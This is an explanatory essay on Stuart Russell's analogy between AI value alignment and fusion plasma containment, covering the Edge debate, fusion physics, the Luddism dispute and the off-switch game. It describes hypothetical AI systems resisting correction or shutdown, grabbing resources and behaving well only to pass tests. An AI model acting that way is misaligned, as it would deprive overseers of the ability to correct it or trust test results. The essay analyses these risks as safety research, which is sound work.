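# Russell's fusion-containment analogy: is alignment part of AI research itself?

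## What did Russell argue in "Of Myths and Moonshine"?

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook. In November 2014 he posted "Of Myths and Moonshine", a comment of a few hundred words, on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers respond to one another's ideas. Near the end he compared AI research to nuclear fusion research. Fusion researchers have to hold an extremely hot plasma in place, and they regard this problem, called containment, as part of their own subject. Russell thought AI researchers should likewise regard giving machines the right objectives as part of theirs.

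That problem is called value alignment, which means making an AI system's objectives agree with what people value. The objectives usually take a mathematical form. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the system tries to make that number as high as possible on average. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70% chance of one worth 2. Its expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so the system will prefer it to a safe action worth 4. The calculation doesn't test whether 10 and 2 were sensible values to assign.

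In *Human-Compatible AI*, a later article in the magazine Noema, Russell rejects the reading of "human values" as one moral code for everybody. He replies that nobody he knows of in the field expects to put a single universal set of values into a machine.

### The discussion on Edge

Russell joined an argument that was already under way. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had recently warned that AI might endanger humanity, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had just published *Superintelligence*, a book about what could happen once machines surpass people in general intelligence. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, thought the whole conversation was confused. Edge published his talk about it on 14 November.

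In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) objects to the story that computers are turning into a new form of life that will replace its makers. He had worked on face recognition himself and liked machine translation, and in his words, "the mythology is the problem, not the algorithms". He compares the story to a religion and blames it for some fairly ordinary harms. Investors believe inflated promises and pull out when the promises fail. People accept recommendations as an accurate picture of their tastes, with no baseline to check them against. They also take translation software for a freestanding intelligence, although millions of human translators supply its examples every day and get nothing for it.

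Lanier uses a thought experiment to address whether AI could destroy civilisation. In it, somebody finds a way to 3-D print cheap assassination drones. In one version, teenagers or terrorists print a great many and send them out to kill. In the other, a self-directed program does the same. Lanier sees no important difference between the two. He argues that the danger lies in the "actuator", the device that acts on the physical world, and that the AI behind it would be "of little importance". He thinks worrying about the algorithm is a way of putting off the harder political job of stopping people from doing harm with such devices.

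Eighteen people replied, and Russell was among the last. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published its own answer to the discussion on 18 November and noted Russell's comment only in a later update. Russell does not mention Lanier. He borrows a phrase from Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, and disagrees with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the only two participants he names.

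Brooks had argued in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that malevolent AI is nothing to worry about for a few hundred years. He reasoned that a machine would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of human beings to be evil towards people, and that deep learning, the technique behind the recent advances, provides neither. His example is the Roomba, the floor-cleaning robot from his former company. It circles over a dirty patch until the sound of dirt in its suction system drops below a threshold, but it does not know that humans or houses exist.

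### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell answers the "centuries" claim with a historical example. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspapers. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalls stopping for a red light at Southampton Row in London and realizing, as he crossed, that Rutherford would be proved wrong by an element whose nucleus splits when it absorbs one neutron and gives off two. Each of the two can split another nucleus, and in a large enough mass the reaction sustains itself. Russell, following the historian Richard Rhodes, dates this to 12 September, so the insight that overturns an expert's denial may come only hours after it.

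Only the idea came that fast, though. Szilard knew of no element that would sustain a chain reaction. He wrongly suspected beryllium because a published figure for the mass of helium was in error. By December 1938 he had given up and written to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction. Then he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium. As the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* recounts, experiments at Columbia University in March 1939 confirmed that uranium releases about two neutrons for each one it absorbs, and the first sustained chain reaction followed on 2 December 1942. The nine years from the traffic light to a working device are still far short of centuries, so the story does count against Brooks's confidence. But it is only one case, and people remember it because the expert turned out to be wrong.

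Rutherford also may not have been wrong in the way the story requires. The physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that he was talking about nuclear reactions set off by a proton beam, which really are a hopeless source of power. The same post reports the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford knew neutrons might work better and deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared the weapon that could follow. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford hid what he expected and his forecast was not at fault. That would still be a reason to be wary of expert reassurance, but a different one from Russell's.

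Russell says the episode proves nothing about AI. In his view, concern requires only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster, not proof. Szilard's circle debated the same question in 1939. Enrico Fermi called a uranium chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at ten per cent. Isidor Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if "we may die of it".

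### Competent machines with the wrong objective

Russell first rejects extrapolations from Moore's law (the regular growth in computing power) and stories in which machines spontaneously become conscious and malicious. His concern is "the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means expected utility and the utility function is presumably written by a human designer. Brooks's objection mostly doesn't address this concern, because a competent machine can do harm without malice.

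Russell sees two difficulties. One is that the utility function may not match what people value, since human values are very hard to define. The other is that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire computing power and material resources, only because these help it do its assigned job. He credits Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with the substantial versions of these arguments.

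MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) spells out the second point. Steven Pinker, the psychologist, had complained in the discussion that AI dystopias give machines the psychology of an alpha male, when being smart is not the same as wanting something. MIRI agrees with Pinker about that, and thinks the danger remains. Take a machine that only wants to calculate digits of pi. More hardware means more digits, so it has a reason to turn whatever it can reach into hardware, and a reason to remove anyone who might interrupt it. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because a machine that no longer cares about pi will calculate fewer digits. (MIRI makes an exception for a system that trusts whoever is making the change to do it better than the system could.)

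The second difficulty makes the first much worse. If people could always switch a machine off and correct its objective, a bad utility function would be an ordinary bug. Once the machine has a reason to prevent the correction, the bug may be permanent. That reason may not apply as broadly as Russell's wording suggests. It is strong for a system that maximises an open-ended total, because extra resources can always increase the total, but it looks weaker for a modest task that ends within hours. MIRI raises the case of goals that don't require maximising anything and refers readers to Bostrom's book for the answer.

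Russell uses the mathematics of optimisation to explain why a slightly wrong objective can give a very wrong result. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the solution may be terrible. Russell compares this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas, where you get "exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

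A toy example (not Russell's) shows the mechanism. A worker divides ten hours between producing output, *x*, and checking it, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 10. Unchecked work is worthless, and so is checking when there is nothing to check, so let the true value be *x* times *y*. An optimiser whose objective is *x* alone will set *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, for a true value of 0. An even split gives the highest possible value, 5 × 5 = 25. The optimiser drops checking, even though the objective doesn't penalise it directly, because the objective counts only output and each hour of checking leaves one less hour to produce it.

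On the way to that corner, going from two hours of output to five raises the true value from 16 to 25, so a weak optimiser looks well behaved and making it stronger looks like progress. Going from five hours to eight brings the true value back down to 16, while measured output keeps rising. Russell's "often" matters too, because if *x* and *y* did not compete for the same ten hours, maximising *x* would give the optimiser no reason to cut *y*. And if the true value were 2*x* + *y*, putting all ten hours into output would be the right answer. So an omitted variable is dangerous when it draws on the same resources as the objective and people can't do without it.

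Russell never addresses Lanier, but his argument bears on Lanier's claim. Lanier stipulates that his two drone scenarios are identical, so comparing them can't show what changes when the decision-maker becomes more capable. MIRI compares his claim to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators, not their intelligence. Russell describes a decision-maker with access, through the Internet, to "billions of screens and most of our infrastructure". Such a system would not need a drone. Lanier is right that a program with no means of acting harms nobody, and controls on dangerous devices make sense whoever operates them, but guarding the actuators becomes difficult when nearly everything can serve as one.

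Russell and Lanier are closer on the mythology than they seem, since Russell also discards the conscious, superior creature that Lanier finds silly. One of Lanier's complaints also fits Russell's account fairly well. Lanier says that a recommendation engine that learns from people it has already influenced ends up measuring which manipulations work. That sounds like an objective that counts whether people accept a suggestion but leaves out something important, whether the suggestion did them any good.

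### Whose job is the utility function?

Russell argued that the field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He added a practical reason to start early, since even fairly unintelligent machines will need some alignment once they work among people. He didn't conclude that AI research should stop or that governments should restrict it. He wrote in 2014 that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and such regulation seemed to him infeasible and misdirected given the research's possible benefits.

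In a short essay for Edge in 2015, Russell argued that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in treating the utility function as given from outside. Researchers built better and better methods for maximising whatever function they were given. If the result was stupid, they could say that the decisions were excellent and the function was wrong, which was not the AI system's fault. Russell asked why it wasn't, since we would blame a person who behaved that way. We expect people to learn what is desirable as well as what is true.

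Russell also offered a first suggestion for how a machine might learn what is desirable, which is to infer it from behaviour. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns something about when coffee is welcome. It learns its part in a joint activity meant to benefit the owner, rather than coming to want coffee itself. Russell didn't expect this to be easy, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and he admitted that nobody knew how much a gain in capability might magnify a small error in alignment. (In the ten-hour case, pushing harder past the midpoint makes the outcome steadily worse.) But he saw reasons for hope. There is a vast record of what people do and of how other people judge it. Companies that want to sell domestic robots and self-driving cars have a financial incentive to solve the problem. And a cautious machine that starts out very unsure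 of human values would have reason to ask before doing anything drastic.

The word "provably" remains awkward because a proof that a machine is aligned with human values needs a precise statement of those values, and Russell had said a few paragraphs earlier that they are hard to pin down. He doesn't explain in the comment what such a proof would look like.

Directly after this proposal, Russell writes that there is "cause for optimism", but only if people accept that alignment belongs to AI itself, "much as containment is an intrinsic part of modern nuclear fusion research". In AI safety, "containment" can also mean keeping a system shut in so that it can't affect the outside world. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reports a lecture in which Russell discussed containment in this sense and value alignment as separate research problems. In the Edge comment,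 Russell is referring to containment in fusion, which he compares to value alignment in AI.

Russell hopes, but does not predict, that AI researchers will solve alignment. His hope depends on their coming to see it as part of their subject, as fusion researchers already see containment. By his account, they did not yet see it that way: the mainstream goal, on which the field was spending billions a year, was to improve decisions "irrespective of the utility function chosen".

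## How far does aligning AI resemble containing a fusion plasma?

Fusion researchers needed no persuading that containment was part of their subject. Because of the fuel it uses, a fusion device without containment returns almost none of the energy put into it.

The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, the products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the missing mass is released as energy. Tammy Ma of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), says the fuel must be dense enough and hot enough, and something must hold it together long enough. Heat matters because nuclei repel one another and fuse only when they collide very fast. At these temperatures, electrons come loose from the atoms, which makes the fuel a plasma. Density matters because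 collisions are rare in a thin gas. The heat must stay in the plasma long enough for fusion to replace what leaks out. Physicists usually call this last requirement confinement, where Russell says "containment".

A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel, confines its plasma with magnetic fields, which keep the charged particles off the walls. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore instead uses lasers to heat a small metal can, filling it with X-rays that blow the outer layer off a fuel capsule inside. The recoil squeezes the fuel. Only the fuel's own inertia then holds it together, so it has to burn before it flies apart. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, calls this "hot and fast fusion" and the tokamak's kind "low and slow".

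### The triple product

Physicists combine the three requirements in one number, the triple product of density, temperature and energy confinement time. Energy confinement time is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat leaks out. It differs from how long the plasma lasts, since a machine that keeps heating its plasma can run for minutes with a confinement time of a few seconds.

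A short calculation shows how large the product has to be. Take equal parts of deuterium and tritium, with *n* nuclei per cubic metre at temperature *T*. Physicists measure *T* in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. Fusion reactions happen at a rate of *n*²⟨σv⟩/4, where ⟨σv⟩ is the reactivity, a measured quantity that depends on temperature. Each reaction makes a helium nucleus carrying ε = 3,500 keV, which stays behind and heats the plasma, while a neutron flies off with the rest. The plasma holds 3*nT* of heat and loses it at the rate 3*nT*/τ, where τ is the confinement time. It can keep itself hot when the heating matches the loss:

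*n*²⟨σv⟩ε/4 = 3*nT*/τ, which gives *nT*τ = 12*T*²/(⟨σv⟩ε).

At 15 keV (about 170 million degrees), the reactivity is about 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second, so the triple product must be about 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, use a fuller formula that also counts the energy a plasma radiates away, which brings the threshold to roughly 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. At 15 keV, a plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre has a density times temperature of 1.5 × 10²¹ keV/m³, so it needs a confinement time of about 2 seconds.

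ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, should pass that. Wurzel and Hsu list its projected values as the same density, a temperature of 20 keV and a confinement time of 3.7 seconds, for a triple product of 7.4 × 10²¹. ITER aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in runs of 400 to 600 seconds. Laser fusion reaches the region in a very different way. In a NIF shot of August 2021, the fuel held together for only about 0.09 billionths of a second, but it was more than a hundred billion times denser than ITER's plasma will be.

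The best result so far is also NIF's. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that on 7 April 2025 the facility released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13. Vincent Tang of the laboratory still gave 8.6 megajoules as the record in March 2026. The gain doesn't count the electricity the lasers draw, which is much more than the energy in their light, so NIF is not yet a power source. No tokamak has reached a gain of 1. The closest, the Joint European Torus (JET) in England, produced about 16 megawatts of fusion power from an input of 26 megawatts in 1997. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building SPARC, a tokamak designed for a gain above 10. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026), who works for the company, expected SPARC to start operating within months.

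### Where the comparison fits

Heat alone is of little use in a fusion reactor. TFTR, an American tokamak, reached 43 keV in the mid-1990s, more than twice the temperature planned for ITER, but that shot produced only about a sixth as much fusion power as was used to heat the plasma. Russell likewise argues that making AI better at reaching an objective is useful only when the objective is right.

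Both problems are also at least largely technical. A government can require a tokamak to hold its plasma, or an AI system to respect human values, but engineers still have to work out how to build one that does.

The people who build the device have to work out containment, and they can't leave it until the end. CFS started with SPARC's magnets because the plasma physicists who reviewed the early plans worried about those most. The underlying science is still a major area of fusion research. In 1982 physicists found that a plasma can switch abruptly into a state that holds its heat much better, but they couldn't reliably predict how much heating power the switch takes. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) describes a new model that does predict it, developed at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne and published in *Physical Review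 Letters*.

In a set of lecture slides, Russell uses this feature of the field to answer the charge that people who worry about AI are Luddites. He asks whether fusion researchers who point out the need for containment are Luddites too. This is a good answer because the fusion researchers who care most about containment are the ones trying to make fusion work.

### When control fails

The comparison is weaker for failures, because a fusion reaction stops when the plasma escapes. Sehila González de Vicente, a fusion physicist at the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, says that "if you cannot control the reaction, the machine switches itself off". ITER's *Safety and the environment* explains that the machine holds less than four grams of fuel at any moment and depends on a continuous supply, so any disturbance ends the reaction. But *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (Griffin, Wallace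 and Brown, 2026) describes disruptions, which are sudden losses of control over the plasma, as one of the biggest obstacles to a future power plant, because they frequently end experiments and damage machines. Disruptions are expensive, but the operators know at once that something has gone wrong.

A misaligned AI can keep working. In the earlier example of the worker with ten hours, the optimiser that dropped checking altogether had the highest measured output but a true value of zero, so anyone who watched only the output would have judged it the best.

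Engineers would describe this as the difference between a functional requirement, which a system must meet to do its job, and a safety requirement, without which it may do its job and still cause harm. A kettle with a broken heating element fails the functional requirement, and its owner finds out on first use. A kettle with bad insulation fails the safety requirement, but it still boils water and may electrocute someone years later. Confinement is chiefly a functional requirement, while alignment is partly a functional requirement and also a safety requirement.

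Confinement time is one factor in the triple product and can't be less than zero, so bad confinement can at worst reduce the energy output to nothing. Poor alignment can make an AI system worse than useless, because a system whose objective conflicts with what people want does harm, and it does more harm the more capable it is.

How much this weakens the analogy depends on the kind of misalignment. If a household robot makes coffee at midnight, its owner notices the fault and returns the robot. For mistakes like this, alignment works much as confinement does, since the product is no good without it. The analogy fails for mistakes that appear late or harm someone other than the customer.

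The word "containment" adds some confusion because a fission plant has a containment building, a heavy shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. The reactor would generate just as much electricity without the shell, which is there to hold in radioactive material that escapes from the core if cooling fails. A fission reactor contains over a hundred tonnes of solid fuel, according to ITER's *Nuclear safety*. Fusion plants need similar barriers on a smaller scale, and ITER also uses "confinement" to mean keeping radioactive tritium inside the machine, with the vacuum vessel as the first barrier. Russell's 2014 analogy compared alignment to containing the plasma, not to these barriers, although he did turn to fission in 2019. A shell around a reactor is more like shutting an AI system in than giving it the right objective.

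Russell could accept all of this and keep his main point, which is about whose problem alignment is rather than how its failure would unfold. An engineer is as responsible for a kettle's insulation as for its heating element. That reply seems largely right, but it concedes a weakness in the analogy. Fusion researchers took on confinement when experiments kept failing in front of them. If a misaligned system can pass for a success, AI researchers feel much less of that pressure and have to choose to take the problem on.

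### Measuring success

Fusion researchers can also tell how well they are doing, but Wurzel and Hsu warn that a high triple product can mislead. A machine called MagLIF exceeded 10²¹, which on their chart of records puts it level with the line for a gain of 1, but its fuel was at 2.6 keV and the line is drawn for about 20. More density can make up for less confinement time, but neither can make up for the wrong temperature. In NIF's best shots, the triple product goes down as the energy released goes up, because the fuel burns so well that it blows apart sooner. So in fusion too, the standard measure of progress doesn't always track the goal. Physicists notice because they can measure the goal directly, by dividing the energy released by the energy delivered.

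Nobody can do this for human values. Giving up on one universal set of values, as Russell does in Noema, removes part of the difficulty but leaves the problem of people who disagree. Suppose a machine serves two people. One plan is worth 10 to the first and nothing to the second, and another is worth 4 to each. The first plan has the higher total, 10 against 8, and the second is better for whoever does worst. More data about the two people won't settle which plan the machine should prefer, because the disagreement is about what counts as better. (The example also assumes that the two people's numbers are on the same scale, which is a dispute of its own.)

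Researchers now use AI to contain fusion plasmas. Griffin and colleagues describe agents that reduce disruptions by adjusting a reactor's controls. These agents use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error to earn a higher score. The task suits them partly because physicists can define a well-contained plasma and write a score for it.

### Plans and chain reactions

A plasma is hard to contain, but it has no goal of escaping. Its behaviour has still surprised people. Budil recalls that John Nuckolls, who proposed laser fusion at Livermore some sixty years ago, predicted that it would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy, but it took about two million. The error is understandable, since Nuckolls had only a pencil and one-dimensional models, but it shows how far off an estimate can be even when nothing is working against the person making it.

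A capable AI system might work against the people trying to align it. If Russell and MIRI are right that such a system has reason to avoid correction, it also has reason to behave well during testing. A magnet setting that held a plasma on Monday will probably hold a similar one on Tuesday, but a good test result is weaker evidence about a system that can plan, since it may have behaved well in order to pass. People also can't count on the system to switch itself off. In the same slides, Russell lists "we can just switch it off" among the reasons people give for not paying attention to the risk.

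In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, objects to a different nuclear comparison, in which AI researchers are handling a kind of "Smartonium" that will start a runaway reaction if enough of it collects in one place. He argues that an intelligence explosion can't happen by accident in this way, because somebody would have to build a system that repeats four steps. The system would run experiments on the world, discover in the results new shortcuts for problems that otherwise take too much computation, use the shortcuts to design new computing devices and algorithms, and give these creations the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. Dietterich considers only the fourth step dangerous, and in 2015 he knew of no system that had taken it.

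This has little bearing on Russell's fusion comparison, because the Smartonium picture comes from fission. Fusion has no such critical mass, and González de Vicente calls a runaway chain reaction in a fusion plant impossible. Russell did tell the story of Szilard's chain reaction, but not as a model of how AI behaves.

Dietterich agrees with Russell that control is necessary, and concludes that people must not give autonomy to systems they don't understand and can't control. But he is less worried than Russell about how to control them. He thinks limiting a new system's resources is easy, because engineers do it every day when they test devices, and he treats the "devious" system that talks people into giving it more as science fiction. But the devices engineers test are like plasmas in that they don't plan, whereas Russell is worried about a system that would have a reason to get around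 the limit.

### Cooperation and competition

Jeffrey Heninger, whose career began in fusion and moved to AI policy, concludes in *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (2025) that the two industries have fairly similar commercial incentives but different cultures. Each has around ten major players, including companies and governments, and in each it takes something like a billion dollars to build anything impressive. AI companies talk openly about beating their rivals and keep their key technologies to themselves, while fusion companies with roots in universities and national laboratories mostly cooperate. CFS, for instance, supplies other fusion companies with the superconducting tape on which its own design depends. Fusion scientists were already cooperating in 1969, when a tokamak in Moscow produced surprisingly good results and Soviet scientists invited a British team to come and measure the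 temperature for themselves.

Several readers replied that the incentives do differ. One argued that the first company to build a very capable AI could use it to build better ones, and so increase its lead over everyone else. Another pointed out that a fusion company whose competitor opens a power plant five years earlier can still build and sell its own. A third thought that fusion companies cooperate because fusion doesn't work yet, and that AI became competitive only once GPT-3, a language model from 2020, convinced people that AI worked. Heninger replied by predicting that after SPARC passes a gain of 5, CFS will still be supplying tape to at least three other fusion startups, or planning to. *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026) reports that some 70% of fusion firms still expect the private industry to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s.

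Heninger is probably right that culture explains part of the gap, but the readers' objection is also strong, since he concedes that AI companies expect far larger rewards from success. For Russell's comparison, however, the important incentive is the narrower one that AI companies have to release first and work on alignment later. An AI company can sell a system whose objective is somewhat wrong, and it may lose customers to competitors if it spends an extra year getting the objective right. Fusion companies have no such reason to put off confinement, because a company that neglects it has no electricity to sell, however it treats its rivals.

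## How did Russell develop the comparison, and what research did it call for?

Russell gives an early version of his fusion reply to the charge of Luddism, or hostility to new technology, in a set of lecture slides titled *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. The slides are on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In them, Russell says the aim is to let AI research continue by making sure it turns out well. He again wants the problem to be "an intrinsic part of the field", and adds that this is common sense and not "Ethics of AI".

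The slides are undated, but they probably date from within months of the Edge comment, because the latest source they cite is from 2014 and Krakovna's 2015 report describes a lecture with nearly the same title. The remark about ethics is again about who is responsible for alignment, since a university can leave the ethics of AI to its philosophers but expects engineers to use common sense themselves.

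*Science* interviewed Russell in July 2015 for *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*. According to Sophos News' *Artificial Intelligence expert likens AI dangers to nuclear weapons*, he urged that students learn to consider human values the way fusion researchers regard containment. This is the most practical version of the idea, since a computer science department could act on it on its own, and many departments used the textbook Russell co-wrote.

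In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell also discussed the phrase "provably aligned", which he had left unexplained on Edge, and called it "deliberately provocative". He hoped to prove that a machine would learn most of the values that people reveal in their behaviour, and that a machine with the basics right could not be very harmful. His model for such a proof comes from air traffic control. Engineers set generous limits on how planes can accelerate, then prove that the control program prevents collisions for any planes within those limits. The proof applies to real planes as long as they stay within the limits. Nobody has a comparable set of limits for human values, and Russell admitted that it might be impossible to prove such things about a program that can rewrite itself.

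### The charge of Luddism

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, soon made the accusation formal. It gives an annual Luddite Award for what it considers the worst anti-technology ideas. ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, alongside states that ban red light cameras, and said that today's neo-Luddites had swapped sledgehammers for "bad ideas". The "alarmists" won with 27% of the public vote.

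Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, had chaired a panel with Russell a few months earlier. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), Atkinson agreed there that researchers should already be working on safety precautions. He worried that talk of doomsday would dry up research money or cause a backlash that stopped progress.

Russell and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015) that the charge of Luddism would also cover Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. These founders of computer science and control theory had both raised the problem. The point was hard to dispute, and Atkinson more or less conceded it. In the award announcement, ITIF (2016) quotes him saying that of course neither Elon Musk nor Stephen Hawking is personally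 a Luddite. He blamed them for encouraging a neo-Luddite mood among the public.

That claim is about the effect of warnings, and the fusion comparison doesn't answer it, because fusion researchers don't frighten anyone by mentioning containment. Russell and Tegmark instead answered that investment in AI had risen to a record during the two years in which the debate intensified. They added that a failure of control could hurt the field more than any warning, by reducing public confidence.

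The two sides also disagreed about timing. In *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths*, Atkinson (2016) treats a machine takeover of humanity as science fiction, yet asks governments to fund research that would make AI safer. He would address risks "if and when they arise". Russell and Tegmark thought the hardest questions might take decades to answer, so it would be too late to start work when the risk arrives.

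Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made the charge in a more psychological form. Russell quotes him in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a magazine article based on the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Etzioni says that every new technology has scared people since weavers threw their shoes into the looms, and that when people don't know what a technology will do to them, "our fearful minds fill in the details". Russell replies that the people who raised concerns about AI include several of its founders, who were not ignorant of it. Even if Etzioni is right about why people are afraid, their fears could still be justified.

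### From fusion to fission

By then Russell was answering critics with a comparison to fission reactors instead of fusion. Etzioni had complained that gloomy predictions ignore AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, compared this to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they have forgotten about cheap electricity. In an Edge conversation of February 2017, reproduced in the blog post *One Way To Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Russell called Chernobyl an object lesson in why it is important to think about containing nuclear reactions. The 2019 article likens accusing AI researchers of Luddism to accusing nuclear engineers of it "when they point out the need for control of the fission reaction".

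The fission comparison avoids the main weakness of the fusion one, because a fusion reaction stops when control fails, whereas a fission accident can spread radioactive material far beyond the plant. Russell also uses fission to answer Atkinson and Etzioni about benefits, arguing that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima deprived the world of much of what nuclear power could have provided. He notes that the industry's net new capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 was about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. The figure doesn't separate the effect of the accidents from other causes, such as building costs, but it is consistent with his claim that without safety there may be few benefits to enjoy.

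Switching the analogy from fusion to fission also has a drawback. Chernobyl supplied electricity for years before it exploded, so an unsafe fission plant can look to its owners like a working one. Fission therefore illustrates the danger better than fusion does, but it is a worse model of a field that deals with the danger because it has to. If anything, the history of fission supports the use of outside inspectors.

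Russell has moved in that direction. In 2014 he thought regulating basic research was infeasible and misdirected. After a 2023 open letter called for a pause on more powerful AI models, he said on a World Economic Forum podcast that governments move slowly and needed the time to catch up. The letter concerned developing and releasing particular systems, so this isn't a direct reversal. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reports that an unnamed chief executive told him companies were in an arms race that only government could stop. The executive didn't expect effective regulation without "a Chernobyl-scale disaster".

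### Making safe AI

Russell returned to the original idea, that alignment belongs inside AI, in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a July 2024 talk to safety researchers. He told them that the phrase "making AI safe" is a trap, because it suggests that somebody else supplies the system and the safety researcher fixes it afterwards, like a person asked to make safe whatever comes out of an alien spaceship. He wants people to make safe AI, by designing systems whose safety follows from how they are built. The field that has to change, he said, is "not AI safety, but AI", and it should become more like aviation and nuclear power.

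Russell illustrates the point with an imaginary aviation industry that gave up on aeroplanes and bred enormous birds instead. When the birds eat their passengers, the regulator refuses to certify them, and the breeders complain that the rules are too strict. Russell thinks AI companies are in the same position as the breeders, because they chose a technology that nobody can make confident statements about and are responsible for solving that problem.

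Russell goes too far when he says that developers who do this properly won't need any testing. As his own air traffic example shows, a proof holds only while the world stays within the assumed limits, and people would still have to check that it does.

At the end of the same talk, he called for an international association for AI safety, a very large research institute, and AI safety companies on the scale of the existing AI companies. But if safety is simply part of building AI, a separate profession with its own association looks like the arrangement he had just called a trap. The companies fit his view best, because they would build provably safe systems from the start instead of patching other people's. The association fits less well, because its job would be to speak and lobby for "the safety community". Ten years after the Edge comment, Russell may have concluded that the mainstream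 field was not going to redefine itself and that a rival had to show it how to change.

### Replacing the standard model

All of this depends on there being another way to build AI. Russell calls the usual way the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. In 2019 he called it "simply bad engineering". He had set out the alternative in his 2016 slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, as three ideas: the robot's only objective is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its best source of information about them.

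The simplest way to use that information is inverse reinforcement learning, Russell's earlier suggestion of inferring values from behaviour. But a person's choice may not reveal the goal behind it. Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want only coffee or to like coffee and tea equally and pick between them at random. It then sees the owner make coffee. A coffee-only owner would always do this and an indifferent one would do it half the time, so the probability that the owner wants only coffee rises from 1/2 to just 1/(1 + ½), or 2/3. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves more generally that when every action that is best under the true goal is also best under a rival goal, a machine can't be certain of the true goal after observing even a perfectly rational person once.

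An owner who knew the robot was learning could do better, for instance by pointedly pushing the tea away. The assistance game allows for this. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. So the machine has a reason to ask questions and proceed carefully, and the person has a reason to teach.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, applied the idea to a machine that can disable its own off switch. When considering an action, the machine can take it immediately, switch itself off, or propose it and let a person decide.

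Suppose an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. If the machine acts at once, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. Deferring to a person who knows the action's value is the best option, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which gives an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

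A machine that expected to lose by acting would not have acted anyway, so the more interesting cases are those where it is confident. The table keeps the same payoffs and raises the probability that the action is good. The last column gives the human error rate above which deferring is no longer the machine's best option, assuming the person errs at random.

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer | Highest tolerable error rate |
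|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 2% |

If the person never errs, deferring is best in every row, because the machine learns from the person's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any uncertain machine facing a rational person. The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more confident and vanishes when it is certain. It also vanishes if the machine treats the use of the switch as a random event, because it then learns nothing about what the person wants.

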